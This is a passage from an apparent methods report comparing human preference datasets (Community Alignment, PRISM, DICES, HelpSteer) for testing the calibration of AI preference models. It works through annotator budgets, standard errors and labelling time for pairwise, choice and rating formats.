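A question that splits people 50–50 should therefore get five annotators for every three who answer a question that splits them 90–10. If half the questions are of each kind, this allocation reduces the average variance by only 6 percent compared with giving every question the same number of annotators. Equal numbers are therefore a reasonable choice for developers who want to estimate shares.

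### Which public datasets could test calibration beyond pairs?

Measuring a share directly requires several people to answer the same question. Many feedback datasets don't have this, including some with rich information about individuals. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot responses. Most wrote their own prompts, so hardly anyone rated the same responses as anyone else. In DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, many people judged whether the same chatbot replies were safe.

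| Dataset | What each person did | People per question | Answers linked by annotator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Picked the best of four responses | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes |
| PRISM | Rated up to four opening responses from 1 to 100 | Usually 1 | Yes |
| DICES, larger set | Judged the safety of replies in 990 conversations | About 60 to 70 | Yes |
| DICES, smaller set | Judged the safety of replies in 350 conversations | 123 before quality checks | Yes |
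| HelpSteer2 | Rated responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities | About 3.5 | No |
| HelpSteer3 preferences | Compared two responses and gave the strength of preference | Up to 3 | No |

"Linked" here means that a code connects each person's answers, without revealing who they are.

Community Alignment is the natural choice for testing first-choice calibration. With ten annotators per prompt, the standard error of a share near 50 percent is about 16 percentage points, so the estimate for any one prompt is rough, but the average over thousands of prompts can be much more precise. Because the dataset links answers by annotator, developers can also study which choices on different prompts tend to go together.

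DICES gives much more precise shares, with a standard error of about 6 points in the larger set and less than 5 in the smaller one. But each conversation has only one reply to judge, so the data can test the calibration of separate ratings but not preferences between responses.

In PRISM, one person's ratings of an opening slate give their order of up to four responses. Nobody else rates the same slate, so the ratings can't be used to calculate the share of people who prefer each response. PRISM is better suited to methods that learn types of people from their answers to different prompts.

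HelpSteer2 has enough ratings to estimate average errors, but a share based on three or four people can be off by 25 percentage points or more. Its main release averages only the annotations that agree most, which is sensible for training one reward model but makes the population look more united than it is. The later HelpSteer comparisons also favour annotations that agree. The publishers released HelpSteer2's individual ratings separately, and those are the ones to use for calibration.

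*Artificial Hivemind* is smaller, but its 25 ratings per response and 25 votes per pair make it more useful for studying disagreement on particular questions. None of these datasets has full rankings of the same slate from many people, so developers who want to test ranking calibration on human preferences would probably have to collect their own.

### What 1,200 judgements can buy

Suppose developers have prompts with three responses each and can pay for 1,200 judgements. If 20 people answer each question, the budget covers 60 questions in any format. The table assumes different people answer different questions.

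| Plan | Prompts covered | Standard error of a share | What it measures directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs | 20, with all three pairs | 11 points at 50% | Pairwise shares | First choices and full rankings |
| 60 choices from three | 60 | 11 points at 33% | First-choice shares | Pairwise shares and full rankings |
| Ratings of 60 responses | 20, with all three responses | 11 points at 50% | Share giving each grade | Pairwise shares, first choices and full rankings |

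The standard error of an observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in the population and n is the number of people sampled, so the format makes little difference to precision. If 40 percent of a population prefer A to B, the share observed in a sample of 20 people will fall between 20 and 60 percent about 19 times out of 20, so the developers may not learn which response the majority prefers.

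With 100 people per question, the standard error at 50 percent falls to 5 points, but the budget then covers only 12 questions. That is enough for 12 three-option choices, or for all the pairs or ratings on four prompts. At the other extreme, the budget could cover 1,200 questions with one person answering each. A single answer gives almost no information about the share on its question, but this plan gives an ensemble the widest variety of training examples.

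How questions are assigned to people matters as much as the format. If the same 20 people judge all three pairs for a prompt, consistent answers give each person's full ranking, and so the first-choice shares. If the same 20 people rate all three responses, their ratings give the joint distribution and each person's order, possibly with ties. Choosing one response from three doesn't give a person's full ranking, because each person answers only one question per prompt.

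### The same budget in hours

The time each judgement takes depends on the format. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites an average human labelling speed of 260 tokens, or word fragments, per minute. If each response has 200 tokens and annotators read it afresh for every question, 1,200 judgements take about 15 hours as ratings, 31 hours as pairs and 46 hours as choices from three. These estimates leave out the time spent reading prompts.

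If the same people judge a whole slate in one sitting, they need to read each response only once, so judging all three pairs takes about 15 hours of reading instead of 31. Fageot and colleagues point out that when reading takes most of the effort, comparing items that someone has already read can take relatively little more.

The main argument for rankings is that they provide more information without extra reading. In the plan that covers 60 prompts with three responses each, annotators have already read all three responses when they name the best. If they also name the worst, the developers get a full ranking from every person and can estimate pairwise shares, first-choice shares and the shares of whole rankings on all 60 prompts. Even if naming the worst counts as another judgement, 1,200 judgements cover 30 prompts with 20 people each, which is more prompts than pairs or ratings would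 cover.

Estimates of how many people hold each full ranking would still be rough. If 5 percent of people hold a ranking, a sample of 20 will miss it more than a third of the time. Developers could also ask some annotators for grades and repeat a few questions later to tell firm preferences from passing ones.

Longer slates spread the budget less well. At the same speed, reading ten responses of 200 tokens takes nearly eight minutes, and the annotator has to remember the first while reading the last. In the experiments described above, people judged only one or two items at a time, so the results don't show how quickly tired annotators become careless with longer slates. Slates of three or four are a safer choice until someone measures this.
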